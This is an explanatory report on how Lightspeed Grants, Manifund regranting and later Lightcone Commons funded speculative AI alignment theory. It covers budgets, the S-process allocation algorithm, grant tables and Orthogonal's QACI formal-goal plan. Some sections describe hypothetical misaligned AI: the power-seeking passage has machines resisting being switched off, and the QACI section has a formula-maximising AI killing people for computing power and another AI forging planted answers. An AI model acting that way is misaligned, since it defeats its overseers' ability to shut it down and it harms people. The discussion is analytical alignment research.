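# Manifund regranting and the 2023 Lightspeed Grants round as funders of speculative alignment theory

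## What were the two channels, and why did they appear in 2023?

Lightspeed Grants and Manifund regranting are two funding channels that began in mid-2023 to offer quick money to people working on reducing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Lightspeed Grants was a single round run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the discussion forum LessWrong. Its largest funder was Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype. The organisers announced a budget of $5 million but recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), or SFF, a grant-recommendation body that Tallinn also finances. Manifund's programme, which is still running, gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who recommend grants on their own judgement. It opened with about $2 million, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, according to Manifund's launch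 announcement.

Both channels funded speculative alignment theory, which is among the hardest work for a funder in this field to judge, but neither was set up for theory alone. Lightspeed also recommended $404,200 for litigation over AI safety and $60,000 for a project on vegan nutrition, and Manifund invited proposals on forecasting and biological risk as well as AI.

### What speculative theory asks

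Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Speculative alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual research whose use for real AI systems is still unproven when it is funded. Much of it belongs to agent foundations, which studies agency, goals and reasoning in formal terms as groundwork for aligning very capable AI.

One example of a speculative question in alignment theory is when a machine will try to gain power. A program built to fetch coffee and a program built to prove theorems have little in common, but both do worse at their jobs if somebody switches them off, so both have some reason to prevent it. To test whether this holds for most goals or only for a few well-chosen examples, a theorist can model the surroundings as a set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a score attached to each state. The theorist can then try to prove that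 under most ways of assigning the scores, the best plan leads to states that leave more options open.

A proof like that applies to an ideal planner whose goal is picked at random from all possible goals. Trained neural networks meet neither condition, so a reader can accept the theorem and still not know what it implies for a system a company is about to release.

Alexander Turner worked on this question in 2020 with $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. Oliver Habryka, who also led Lightcone and ran Lightspeed, was one of the LTFF's managers. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes his notes on Turner and on another theorist, Vanessa Kosoy. In them, Habryka is unusually frank about how little information a funder may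 have.

Kosoy uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment, and the LTFF gave her $100,000, half her stipend for two years. Habryka wrote that he found her work technically dense and had met nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied instead on good references and on her comments in other discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep grasp of the problem. He guessed that her research would expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to work, but he told readers not to put much trust in that guess because he was largely deferring to others.

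The difficulty with Turner was different, because Habryka could follow the research but had disagreed with its direction for most of Turner's career. He still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from an approach he thought fruitless. That is a defensible reason to fund someone, but an outsider can't check it, because the evidence is one grantmaker's surprise. Habryka also regretted the formal, academic presentation of the power-seeking theorems, which had led people to read more into the results than they supported. Funders can therefore overestimate what a grant achieved even when it produced a finished proof.

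Theoretical work also takes longer to judge. An experiment on an existing model usually produces a result within months, even if it is negative. A theorist with nothing applicable to show two years into a grant may be on the wrong track, or may be where a successful theorist would be at that stage, and the two cases look the same to a funder.

How a funder combines opinions therefore matters. Commenting on Manifund's launch, Ozzie Gooen drew on his experience of the LTFF to describe a system in which managers score each proposal and the fund pays for those above a certain average. This rule puts a project that only one manager understands at a disadvantage, although the grants to Kosoy and Turner show that such a project could still be funded. The SFF's method, which Lightspeed adapted, deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. At Manifund, a project needs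 the support of only one regrantor to be funded.

### The money in early 2023

The idea of regranting came from the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 as the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund argued in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. It would therefore give discretionary budgets to independent part-time grantmakers and screen their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The program started with 21 grantmakers and had more than 100 by April, with over $100 million set aside for a trial of about six months.

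In a progress update on results up to mid-June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 168 regrants worth about $31 million, 60 of them on artificial intelligence, and called regranting the funding model it was most excited about. It reported that most of the regrants were for opportunities its staff would not otherwise have known of, and that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as its open call for applications. Eleven large regrants made up $23 million of the total, while 110 were under $50,000 each and came to about $2 million together. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The fund was assessing its own program after four months, when the projects had barely begun.

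Theory also benefited from the boom. The Future Fund awarded $1.5 million through its open call to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with his students and collaborators.

Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, in an open letter saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Manifund's launch announcement later put the programme's regrants at roughly $100 million over six months, but that looks like the budget rather than the spending. The Future Fund's own count in June was less than a third of that sum, though some more money will have gone out over the summer.

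Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had become more dominant. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, compared with about $30 million for the SFF (including Lightspeed) and $4.3 million for the LTFF. People it did not fund had few other funders to turn to. Its median AI safety grant was $257,000, compared with $100,000 for the SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF. Open Philanthropy did support individuals who were changing career, but a year's living costs for a lone theorist were well below its usual grant size. It was also short of staff. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working primarily on technical AI safety.

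The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious funder for speculative alignment theory, but by mid-2023 it was short of money. Applications had risen from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for long-term causes shrank. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The fund was spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on July 3 it held $992,870.53 in reserve, roughly one month's grants. It had put on hold about the weakest 40% of the applications that still cleared the higher bar, and it hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

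Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and the two were now trying to separate. For six months, Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund's ability to pay a theorist in the autumn depended partly on how much small donors gave in the summer.

The SFF had more money but was slower, with two rounds a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists 30 recommendations from the first round of 2023, totalling about $20.5 million, with Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, as funders. All but two were for more than $100,000, and nearly all went to established organisations or research groups. A person with an idea and no institution could apply only with some difficulty, and after missing one round might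 wait half a year for the next.

### Why two new channels, and why then

When Habryka opened Lightspeed in June 2023, he said that existing funders made applicants fill in needlessly complicated forms and could leave them for months without an answer. He also described "donor-chicken", which others call funder chicken, where each donor waits for another to pay first, so a project they both like is delayed or goes unfunded. For someone testing a small idea, the uncertainty could be a greater burden than the work. The complaint about speed does not fit every case, since the LTFF's median response time in the period was 29 days. But half of its applicants waited at least that long, and the fund had put some approved grants on hold.

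Habryka also expected new donors. Public concern about AI had risen sharply that spring, and he thought many people would soon want to give money to reduce the risk without knowing whom to give it to. Lightspeed was meant to let them see the applications and choose whose judgement to rely on. The new channels were thus set up in response to a shortage, with the expectation that it would be brief.

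Manifund came out of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, started Manifund, and Rachel Weinberg wrote most of the site's code. They adapted the Future Fund's regranting model. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors and kept the list of them private, while Manifund relied on volunteers and published their names, grants and written reasons. Manifund also let anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. The largest difference was the total budget, which was about a fiftieth of what the Future Fund had set aside.

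Both teams already had close ties to existing funders. The LTFF had paid Chen and his two co-founders $200,000 in early 2022 to build Manifold, and a Future Fund regrantor had then put $1 million into the company. In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.24 million for Manifold Markets and $1.73 million for Lightcone. Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, which Habryka helped to manage. Applicants in the summer of 2023 could apply to more funders, but it is less clear how many independent opinions those funders represented. This matters for any claim that the new channels rescued projects that others had rejected.

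### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- June 2023: Lightcone opened applications for Lightspeed, with a deadline of July 6.
- Summer 2023: Manifund announced its programme with 14 regrantors, each with a budget between $50,000 and $400,000.
- August 2023: Lightspeed sent out decisions. In the same month four Manifund regrantors, Weinberg among them, gave $143,000 to start a research organisation called Timaeus, as Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recalls.
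- Second half of 2023: the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its own round alongside Lightspeed and published both sets of amounts together. Lightspeed's $9.62 million was slightly more than the $9.16 million that the SFF's evaluators recommended.
- 2024: no second Lightspeed round followed. Tallinn went on giving through the SFF, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) expected $19.86 million to go out, all of it his.
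- 2025: Manifund (2025) began another round of regranting, with several former grantees now among the regrantors. In November Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving.
- First half of 2026: the 2025 cycle came to an end, with regrantors having spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. By July, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million since the start, by the count in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public dashboard.
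- 2026: the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Moskovitz beside Tallinn as a source of money for some of its grants, including $37,000 and $166,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. The SFF planned to give $20–40 million in the year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).
- 2026: Manifund was raising money for its next cohort. If it reached $2 million, it hoped to give $50,000 to each person named in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), not all of whom had agreed to take part.

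## How did Lightspeed decide who got money, and why was there only one round?

Anyone could apply to Lightspeed, including people with no charity or university behind them. Hack Club Bank, which lends its charitable status to small projects, could receive the money for applicants without a legal entity. The form asked for a plain account of the project and a rough budget, and Habryka wanted it to take one to two hours. Applicants could request $5,000 to $5 million. Lightcone held a video call every Thursday until the deadline for applicants who feared they would put the form off or spend days polishing it.

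The two-hour target was optimistic for some people. The budget had to include payroll or self-employment tax, and a reader of the announcement objected that working out the tax alone could take more than two hours. Habryka conceded the point and told people in that position to apply anyway. They could keep editing the application after submitting it.

To show what he was looking for, Habryka listed seven earlier grants from the LTFF and the SFF that he thought particularly good. They included a podcast, a training programme for alignment researchers, a forecasting website and $13,000 for scientists developing a vaccine they could take themselves. The closest to theory was a $72,000 grant for a retreat for the winners of a contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. None of the seven paid a lone theorist to do research for a year, so theorists could learn from the list that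 unusual projects were welcome, but not much about their own chances.

### From application to decision

Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators to judge the applications, based on their general reasoning ability and how many applicants and referees they knew. Habryka described Lightspeed as a kind of spin-off from the SFF, intended partly to make different ways of distributing Tallinn's money compete. None of Lightspeed's evaluators took part in the SFF round before or after it, so he thought it well worth applying to both.

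The two rounds were less separate in setting amounts. Lightspeed settled its grants first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then used those figures as inputs to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both (SFF, 2023). An applicant who did well at Lightspeed could therefore expect less from the SFF. Applying to both gave a project a second set of judges, though both sets were advising largely the same donor.

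Applicants who could not wait for the full round could ask for what Lightspeed called a venture grant, which one person could make before the round ended. They ticked a box, briefly explained the hurry, and were supposed to get an answer within 14 days. Habryka also recommended venture grants to people unsure whether they would go ahead with a project, because a withdrawal after the final allocation would be awkward to handle.

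Lightspeed had no venture grantmakers of its own in 2023, so it used the SFF's. The SFF gives some people budgets for speculation grants, which each of them can make alone and immediately, and Lightspeed let them spend those budgets on its applicants. The evaluators would later judge every venture grant, and Lightspeed would raise or cut the grantmaker's budget according to how much good the grant seemed to have done.

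A speculation grant usually counted towards whatever the full round recommended later. Lightspeed recommended $297,818 for the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, a training programme that had already received a speculation grant of $885,000, so the programme got no additional money from Lightspeed. The same rule cancelled about $450,000 of Lightspeed's recommendations across four organisations, so the $9.62 million total slightly overstates the new money.

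### The algorithm

Lightspeed adapted a method that the SFF calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable an additional dollar would be at each level of funding. The curve for a theorist who needs $60,000 to live on for a year might stay high up to $60,000 and then fall steeply, since more money would not lead to more research. The curve for an organisation that could hire five more people would slope down gently.

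Let v(p, x) be the value of one more dollar to project p when p already has x dollars. An evaluator wants to divide a budget B among the projects so that the total area under the curves is as large as possible. If all the curves slope downwards, the evaluator can do this by giving each dollar to the project whose curve is highest at its current funding, until the budget runs out. The next dollar would then do about equally well at any of the projects that received only part of what they could use.

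Several evaluators will often like the same project, and without some correction it would get its money several times over. Lightspeed's algorithm dealt with this in four steps:

1. The funders decide how much money each evaluator should distribute. The software works out what each evaluator would do with that budget if there were no other evaluators.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project's funding, the software refunds part of it to each of them. If k evaluators overlap, each gets back (k − 1)/k of the dollar. Four evaluators who each give a project $1,000 get back $750 apiece, and the project receives $1,000.
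3. Each evaluator spends the refund on whatever they would fund next, ignoring what the others are doing.
4. The software repeats the process until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose that evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. Both give $60,000 to project P. A gives the other $40,000 to Q, a piece of unusual mathematics that B thinks is pointless, and B gives $40,000 to R. Their funding for P overlaps completely, so each gets half back, $30,000. A spends the refund on S, and B spends theirs on T.

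| Project | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, which both support | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Q, A's favourite | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| R, B's favourite | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| S, A's next choice | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| T, B's next choice | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If A and B had both chosen S with their refunds, they would have overlapped again and each received $15,000 back, then perhaps $7,500, and so on. The process ends because each refund is smaller than the last.

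Q gets the full amount A wanted it to have, regardless of B's low opinion. If the fund averaged scores instead, A might give Q nine out of ten and B might give it two, and Q's average of 5.5 would lose to a project that both evaluators considered a passable six. If the fund averaged dollar amounts, Q would get $20,000, which may be useless to someone who needs $40,000 to take the year off work.

Unusual theory tends to be in Q's position, because few people can follow it and those who do often disagree about how useful it is. The five evaluators directed $9.62 million, an average of about $1.9 million each, so one who was convinced by a theorist could pay a $100,000 stipend with about 5% of that share. But an applicant with a bad idea also needs to persuade only one evaluator. B could try to talk A out of such a grant, and funders who distrusted A's judgement could give A a smaller budget,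 but B could not veto the grant.

Habryka wrote that the method relied on assumptions that were "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible". One of them must be that evaluators draw their curves honestly. If B guesses that A will pay for P anyway, B can pretend not to care about it. A then pays the full $60,000 and gets no refund, so S receives nothing, while B has an extra $30,000 for T. This is funder chicken again, but between evaluators. Lightspeed guarded against it by having the funders review the evaluators' reasoning and letting them change how much they gave, or withdraw, after seeing all the evaluations.

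### Demand and supply

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. The default amounts totaled around $150 million, an average of about $250,000 per request, and the maximum amounts totaled $350 million. The announced budget of $5 million would have covered about 3% of the default total.

Most of that demand was for work that Habryka did not want to fund. He went through the applications himself and found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the SFF and the LTFF, and he thought he might have found another $5–10 million with more time. At that stage he expected to distribute $5–10 million, and the final figure was close to the top of that range. By his standard, at least a third of the good work went without Lightspeed money, and probably more, since the other evaluators will not have chosen exactly the grants he would have.

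The money went out in two tranches. The entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list add up to about $5.67 million for the first and $3.95 million for the second, across 95 awards. Sixty-eight of the awards included money from the first tranche, and the other 27 came entirely from the second. Habryka later recalled that more money had arrived after the first decisions and that Lightspeed had reversed some rejections as a result. The figures fit his account, since the first tranche is not far above the announced budget and the 27 later awards probably include the reversals. One of the 27 was $29,400 to Timaeus, the new organisation that Manifund's regrantors were backing at the same time.

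Lightspeed's awards ranged from $1,000 to $493,000. The median was $54,900, between the typical grants of the LTFF and the SFF, so half of the awards were no larger than about a year of a modest salary.

Much less is known about the evaluators' reasons. Habryka had warned applicants that Lightcone, the evaluators or the funders might publish evaluations. But the SFF's list gives the purpose of most Lightspeed grants as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", and no such announcement seems to have followed. Outsiders can't tell whether a theory grant had five supporters or one, so they can't check how often the algorithm funded a project that most evaluators disliked.

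### Promised and actual dates

Habryka promised decisions within 60 days, around the start of August 2023, and within 14 days for people who chose the venture option. Some readers of the announcement were sceptical. One complained that effective altruist organisations regularly missed their own deadlines for replying, which harmed applicants' mental health, and asked why this fund would be different. Habryka called the criticism fair, but he was confident about August because the date was built into the evaluation process. He also expected to meet the 14-day deadline, but warned that Lightspeed might do so by rejecting a lot of people.

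On July 29, Lightspeed emailed the more than 200 people who had asked for both a venture grant and the full evaluation. It told them that the venture grant period had ended, that they should expect a final decision around August 14, and that money would go out by the end of the month.

Anyone who applied on the last day, July 6, should have had a venture decision by July 20. Habryka later said that Lightspeed had told everyone within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant. If so, the July 29 email only formally closed that option. If some of those 200 people first heard from that email, Lightspeed missed the 14-day deadline it had promised them by at least nine days.

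The main decisions were close to schedule. Habryka remembered the round as finishing on time or perhaps a week or two late, and at least one applicant's email went out on August 8. That email bounced, so the applicant, who had proposed monitoring wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months and assumed he had been rejected. Habryka found the error after the applicant asked in public.

Another commenter remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected but still arriving fairly quickly. The commenter valued having a clear date and found Lightspeed much better than the LTFF in that respect. They also thought the S-process was a strange choice for a fund meant to be fast, since it cannot run until every evaluator has submitted their figures. Habryka replied that the speed came from the speculation grants, which he called by far the fastest way he knew of to decide on grants.

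That defence is reasonable for applicants who got a fast grant, but those grants depended on a budget holder happening to notice and like the project. A theorist whose work took days to understand was poorly placed to get a decision within two weeks and probably had to rely on the slower process.

### Why Lightspeed stopped

When Lightspeed announced its first round, it said there would "probably" be more money in later rounds. When a reader asked when the second would start, Habryka replied that there probably would not be one. Traders on Manifold Markets then put the chance of another round by the end of 2024 at 30%.

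When people later asked Habryka about running another round, he gave money as one of the main obstacles. He meant money to run the fund, since Lightspeed had ended up with nearly twice the grant budget it had announced. The round paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used around eight months of Lightcone's staff time. A substantial part of that time was Habryka's own, which he valued at about $700,000 a year to the organisation, although he drew no salary. If all eight months had been his, the round would have cost roughly $570,000, or 6% of the amount it recommended in grants. He thought Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year in operating money to keep running rounds.

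Open Philanthropy was an obvious place to look for funding. According to Habryka, it told Lightcone that it would pay only for the work on LessWrong, and even that funding disappeared soon afterwards. The grant record supports most of this. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million to Lightcone over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. The exploratory work goes slightly beyond what Habryka described and might have included a grantmaking experiment at the start, but an established fund with annual running costs would have been harder to describe as exploratory.

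The second obstacle was a lawsuit against Lightcone by the bankrupt exchange FTX. Habryka said this did not combine well with distributing millions of dollars.

The new donors he had hoped for may also have been slow to appear, since the SFF's list attributes all $9.62 million to Tallinn. With Tallinn as practically the only source, a second Lightspeed round would have cost Lightcone half a million dollars a year to do what the SFF was already doing for him.

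### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone returned to the idea three years later, when Habryka (2026) announced in *Lightcone Commons* a permanent platform that would take applications continuously and make grants every three months. He expected $15–25 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund, another AI safety fund, offered about $2 million each. Smaller donors brought the tentative total to around $24 million. Most of the likely money thus came from funders other than Tallinn, and his condition gave them a reason to commit.

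The platform also earns income through fees. Funders pay 3% to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators they rely on, with discounts for large donors. On $20 million, Lightcone would receive $600,000, more in one round than Habryka had wanted for a whole year of Lightspeed, though four rounds a year will need more staff. If all $20 million went through evaluators, they would share $400,000, compared with $100,000 in 2023. Evaluators now earn more when funders entrust more money to them, which rewards people who explain their judgement well and possibly also people who tell donors what they like to hear.

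Lightcone Commons keeps the core of the SFF's process. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), one of the evaluators, reports that the SFF's method has barely changed since he first took part in 2021, apart from a new preliminary stage for sifting applications. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators still rank projects in the order they would fund them, and the software still divides the cost when they agree. Funders still decide how much to entrust to each evaluator, and they can also choose projects directly.

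Lightspeed split each shared dollar equally among funders, whereas Lightcone Commons splits it in proportion to their budgets. If A had $300,000 and B had $100,000, A would pay $45,000 of P's $60,000 and B would pay $15,000. When one funder wants to give a project $100,000 and another wants to give it $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Nobody can veto a grant, so one funder with a large enough budget can still fund a project in full.

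An unusual theory proposal's chance of winning over an evaluator depends on who reads it. The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early work on agent foundations took place, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who had received Lightspeed money herself. At the SFF, every evaluator is supposed to skim all the applications, and at least one investigates each. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons no longer have to look at every application, because staff rate each one from one to five stars and evaluators can keep to the subjects they know. One reader asked Habryka whether those ratings would influence where the money went. This is a serious concern for theorists, because the one evaluator who would have understood a dense proposal might never read it if staff gave it two stars.

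Quick grants still exist but are now called direct grants. A funder gives a grantmaker a budget to spend immediately, without consulting anyone. If the grantmaker gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project money, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantmaker's budget. A commenter on a post by Manifund (2026) said this repayment would give small funders a reason to seek out projects that a larger funder was likely to support and fund them first, instead of avoiding them.

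For everyone else, the first round was slower than Lightspeed. Applications closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due by October 23, and one reader calculated that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed closing date and that the average wait afterwards would be about two months. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He also wanted most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks through direct grants, though he expected these to be scarce at first. Lightspeed's experience is a reason to be cautious about that last target.

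The Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page keeps the short form, with four required sections on the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details. Some people do not need to fill it in, because the platform imports recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and a site called grantmaking.ai. That saves applicants time and lets more funders see an obscure project. The platform also brings the LTFF, Tallinn and Moskovitz into one process, where they read the same evaluations, so their decisions may become less independent than they were in 2023.

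By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. It was also taking applications through an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought, and those applications also enter the general round. On November 23, Young (2026) wondered in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* whether the field was back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022" and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make regranting go better this time. Applicants who missed the August deadline can expect an answer by about January 23, 2027.

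## Which theory projects did Lightspeed fund, and what became of them?

Lightspeed recommended $1.74 million, about 18% of its $9.62 million round, for eight projects whose names suggest speculative theory. Orthogonal, a new organisation, got $493,000, the largest award Lightspeed made. Six of the eight awards were above the round's median of $54,900.

| Recipient, as listed | First tranche | Second tranche | Total |
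|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $55,000 | $493,000 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $316,900 | $23,000 | $339,900 |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $203,200 | $66,000 | $269,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $56,000 | $266,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | $185,500 | $46,000 | $231,500 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $85,400 | $15,000 | $100,400 |
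| Fox Agency Research | $31,500 | $1,000 | $32,500 |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Total | $1,479,500 | $262,000 | $1,741,500 |

The amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, but deciding which grants count as speculative theory takes some judgement. Five of the eight are listed by name only, and the other three are described only as "General Support". Two of those three, ALTER and ACS, also do work outside speculative theory, and the list does not show how they divided the money.

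Four more grants might count as theory. One, for $116,500, funded work on shard theory, the idea that a trained network's values consist of many separate influences that different situations activate. Its label also includes "Model Internals", so the work was probably at least partly experimental. Someone called Shai got $75,500 for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and someone called Carroll got $50,900 for developmental interpretability, which uses a lot of mathematics. The fourth label, "Carey AI Safety Research" ($191,000), is too vague to classify.

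| Rows counted | Amount | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| The eight in the first table | $1,741,500 | 18.1% |
| The eight plus the four borderline rows | $2,175,400 | 22.6% |
| The eight without ALTER and ACS | $1,170,100 | 12.2% |
| Both changes together | $1,604,000 | 16.7% |

The eight theory projects received 26% of the first tranche, when Lightspeed had little more than its announced budget, and 7% of the second. Adding the borderline rows changes those figures to 29% and 13%, so theory's share fell either way. At least one evaluator probably ranked theory near the top. Or the theorists may have asked for only a little more than they got at first, so the extra money had to go elsewhere.

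Orthogonal was due $713,000, made up of a $438,000 first tranche from Lightspeed and a $275,000 speculation grant. The table's Lightspeed column lists $493,000, with the first tranche in brackets, and its SFF column lists $0, with the speculation grant in brackets. According to the footnotes, the speculation grant replaced Lightspeed's $55,000 second tranche but not the first. The Lightspeed figure alone is therefore $220,000 too low, and adding $275,000 to it gives a total that is $55,000 too high.

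The list gives only surnames for four of the recipients. "Payor" is very probably James Payor, who was publishing on cooperation between AI agents in the months before the round. Hebbar, Jha and Fox remain unidentified, because a surname and a two- or three-word label are not enough to match a grant to a researcher's papers. Their awards total $402,100, almost a quarter of the theory money, and it is not possible to say what that money produced.

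### Orthogonal's plan for a formal goal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal in 2023 as a European non-profit for agent foundations. In the founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within months or years and hoped to run a fellowship if the money allowed. Leake already had funding from the LTFF.

Orthogonal wanted to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* argues that a goal defined through a concept in the AI's own picture of the world, such as "person" or "harm", may stop working when the AI learns more and reorganises that picture. A formula would keep its meaning however much the AI learned. The plan therefore requires both a formula that would lead an unlimited computer to do good things and a limited AI that maximises it well enough.

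Leake also had an unusual argument for ignoring existing AI systems. Leake argued that if somebody published a way to build a strongly goal-directed AI, everyone would die soon afterwards. Anybody still alive will therefore have seen only other kinds of AI, such as language models, and can't conclude that the dangerous kind is hard to build. One reader replied that the history of AI needs no such explanation, since people may simply have lacked the computing power, experiments and thinking time. The reader's account is simpler, and Leake's argument also explains away in advance the most obvious evidence against it, which is that no such AI has appeared.

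The formula itself is called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and pronounced "quashy". It defines a good action as one that a particular person would endorse after thinking for a very long time. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, develops it as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set out the full mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

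1. Somebody generates several gigabytes of random data on a computer. The file is so long that an identical one is very unlikely to exist anywhere else by chance.
2. The person opens the file straight away. In reality it contains only noise, so they do nothing. If it had contained a readable question, they would have spent about a week on it and saved a signed answer.
3. The formula covers every universe that a computer could simulate, gives each one a weight, and looks for the file in all of them.
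4. Wherever the file turns up, the formula replaces the noise with a real question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions. It then follows that altered universe forward until the person's signed answer appears.
5. The formula reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1.
6. The AI picks the action with the highest expected score, outputs it once and stops.

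The simplest way to combine the answers is a weighted average:

S(a) = Σ w(h) · s_h(a)

Here a is an action and h is a hypothesis about which universe is the real one and where in it the file is. The hypothesis has weight w(h), and s_h is the scoring function that the person in h would eventually return. The action could be a command for a computer to run. Leake expected the action to create a better AI, which would then do the remaining work.

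Most of the mathematics is for finding the file. Suppose ω is the complete state of a universe at one moment and b is the file. The formula uses pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits ω into the file and the rest, r, so f(ω) = (b, r). Program g combines r with a different file, b′, to form a new state, so g(b′, r) = ω′. Applying f to ω′ should then give b′ again.

Many pairs of programs can do this, and most are useless. A program could contain the whole file and return it even when the universe is empty. The formula therefore gives less weight to longer programs. If the file has n random bits, a program that contains it has its weight cut by a factor of roughly 2ⁿ, whereas a program that reads a specific part of one computer's memory can be much shorter. The formula also gives more weight to pairs that run quickly, and to pairs whose altered universe has much the same past as the original.

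Some of the choices are fairly arbitrary. Leake weights each moment in a universe by the inverse square of the number of computing steps needed to reach it, so later moments count less. An exponential decline would have given almost no weight to any universe as old as ours. When a character asks why not use some other slowly falling curve, the answer is that one has to pick something and the square is simple.

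A week is too short to work out what would be good for the world, so the person can answer with a formula that puts a new question to the same person at the start of the same week, along with notes on progress so far. That version can do the same, and so on. If one version has an accident, others working in parallel can carry on. An answer can also include a calculation too large for any real computer, and the next version receives the result. These weeks exist only as terms in a formula whose value the AI has to estimate, so none of them actually happens.

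The week also comes before the AI's launch, which is meant to stop the AI from manipulating the person. An AI that could question a living user might word its questions to get the most convenient answer. To establish the date, the formula looks for two more large files, one made before the question file and one made after it but before the launch. Leake and Persson suggested filling them with a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of QACI.

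### Could QACI work?

*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 defence of QACI, argues that the AI only needs to make good guesses about the formula's value, not calculate it. This responds to the usual first objection to QACI, that no computer could simulate every possible universe. Leake gives the example of asking whether a boy in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Anyone can guess, even though a strict answer would require simulating the universe from its beginning to that boy. A very capable AI could similarly guess what a person would say after long reflection.

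The reply deals with the objection to the definition, but it makes the AI harder to build. QACI is useful only with an AI that is already extremely good at guessing and that tries to maximise this formula and nothing else. Leake openly acknowledged that such an AI would kill everyone if it could, to get more computing power for its guesses, because the formula gives it no reason to care about the world around it. Its builders would have to isolate it so completely that its single output was its only influence on the world. Leake listed this isolation among the open problems and asked people with ideas about building the AI to contact Orthogonal privately, since publishing them could help others build a dangerous one. Much of the plan was therefore unavailable to outside readers.

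The formula could also find the wrong file. Random mistakes should roughly cancel out in the average, but deliberate ones would not. Another AI, either a later one on Earth or one in another possible universe, could plant copies of the file or forge answers to it. Suppose the real person gives a good action 0.9 and a harmful action 0.2, while a forger gives them 0 and 1. The good action wins by 0.63 to 0.44 if the real person has 70% of the weight, but the harmful action wins by 0.68 to 0.36 if the real person has only 40%.

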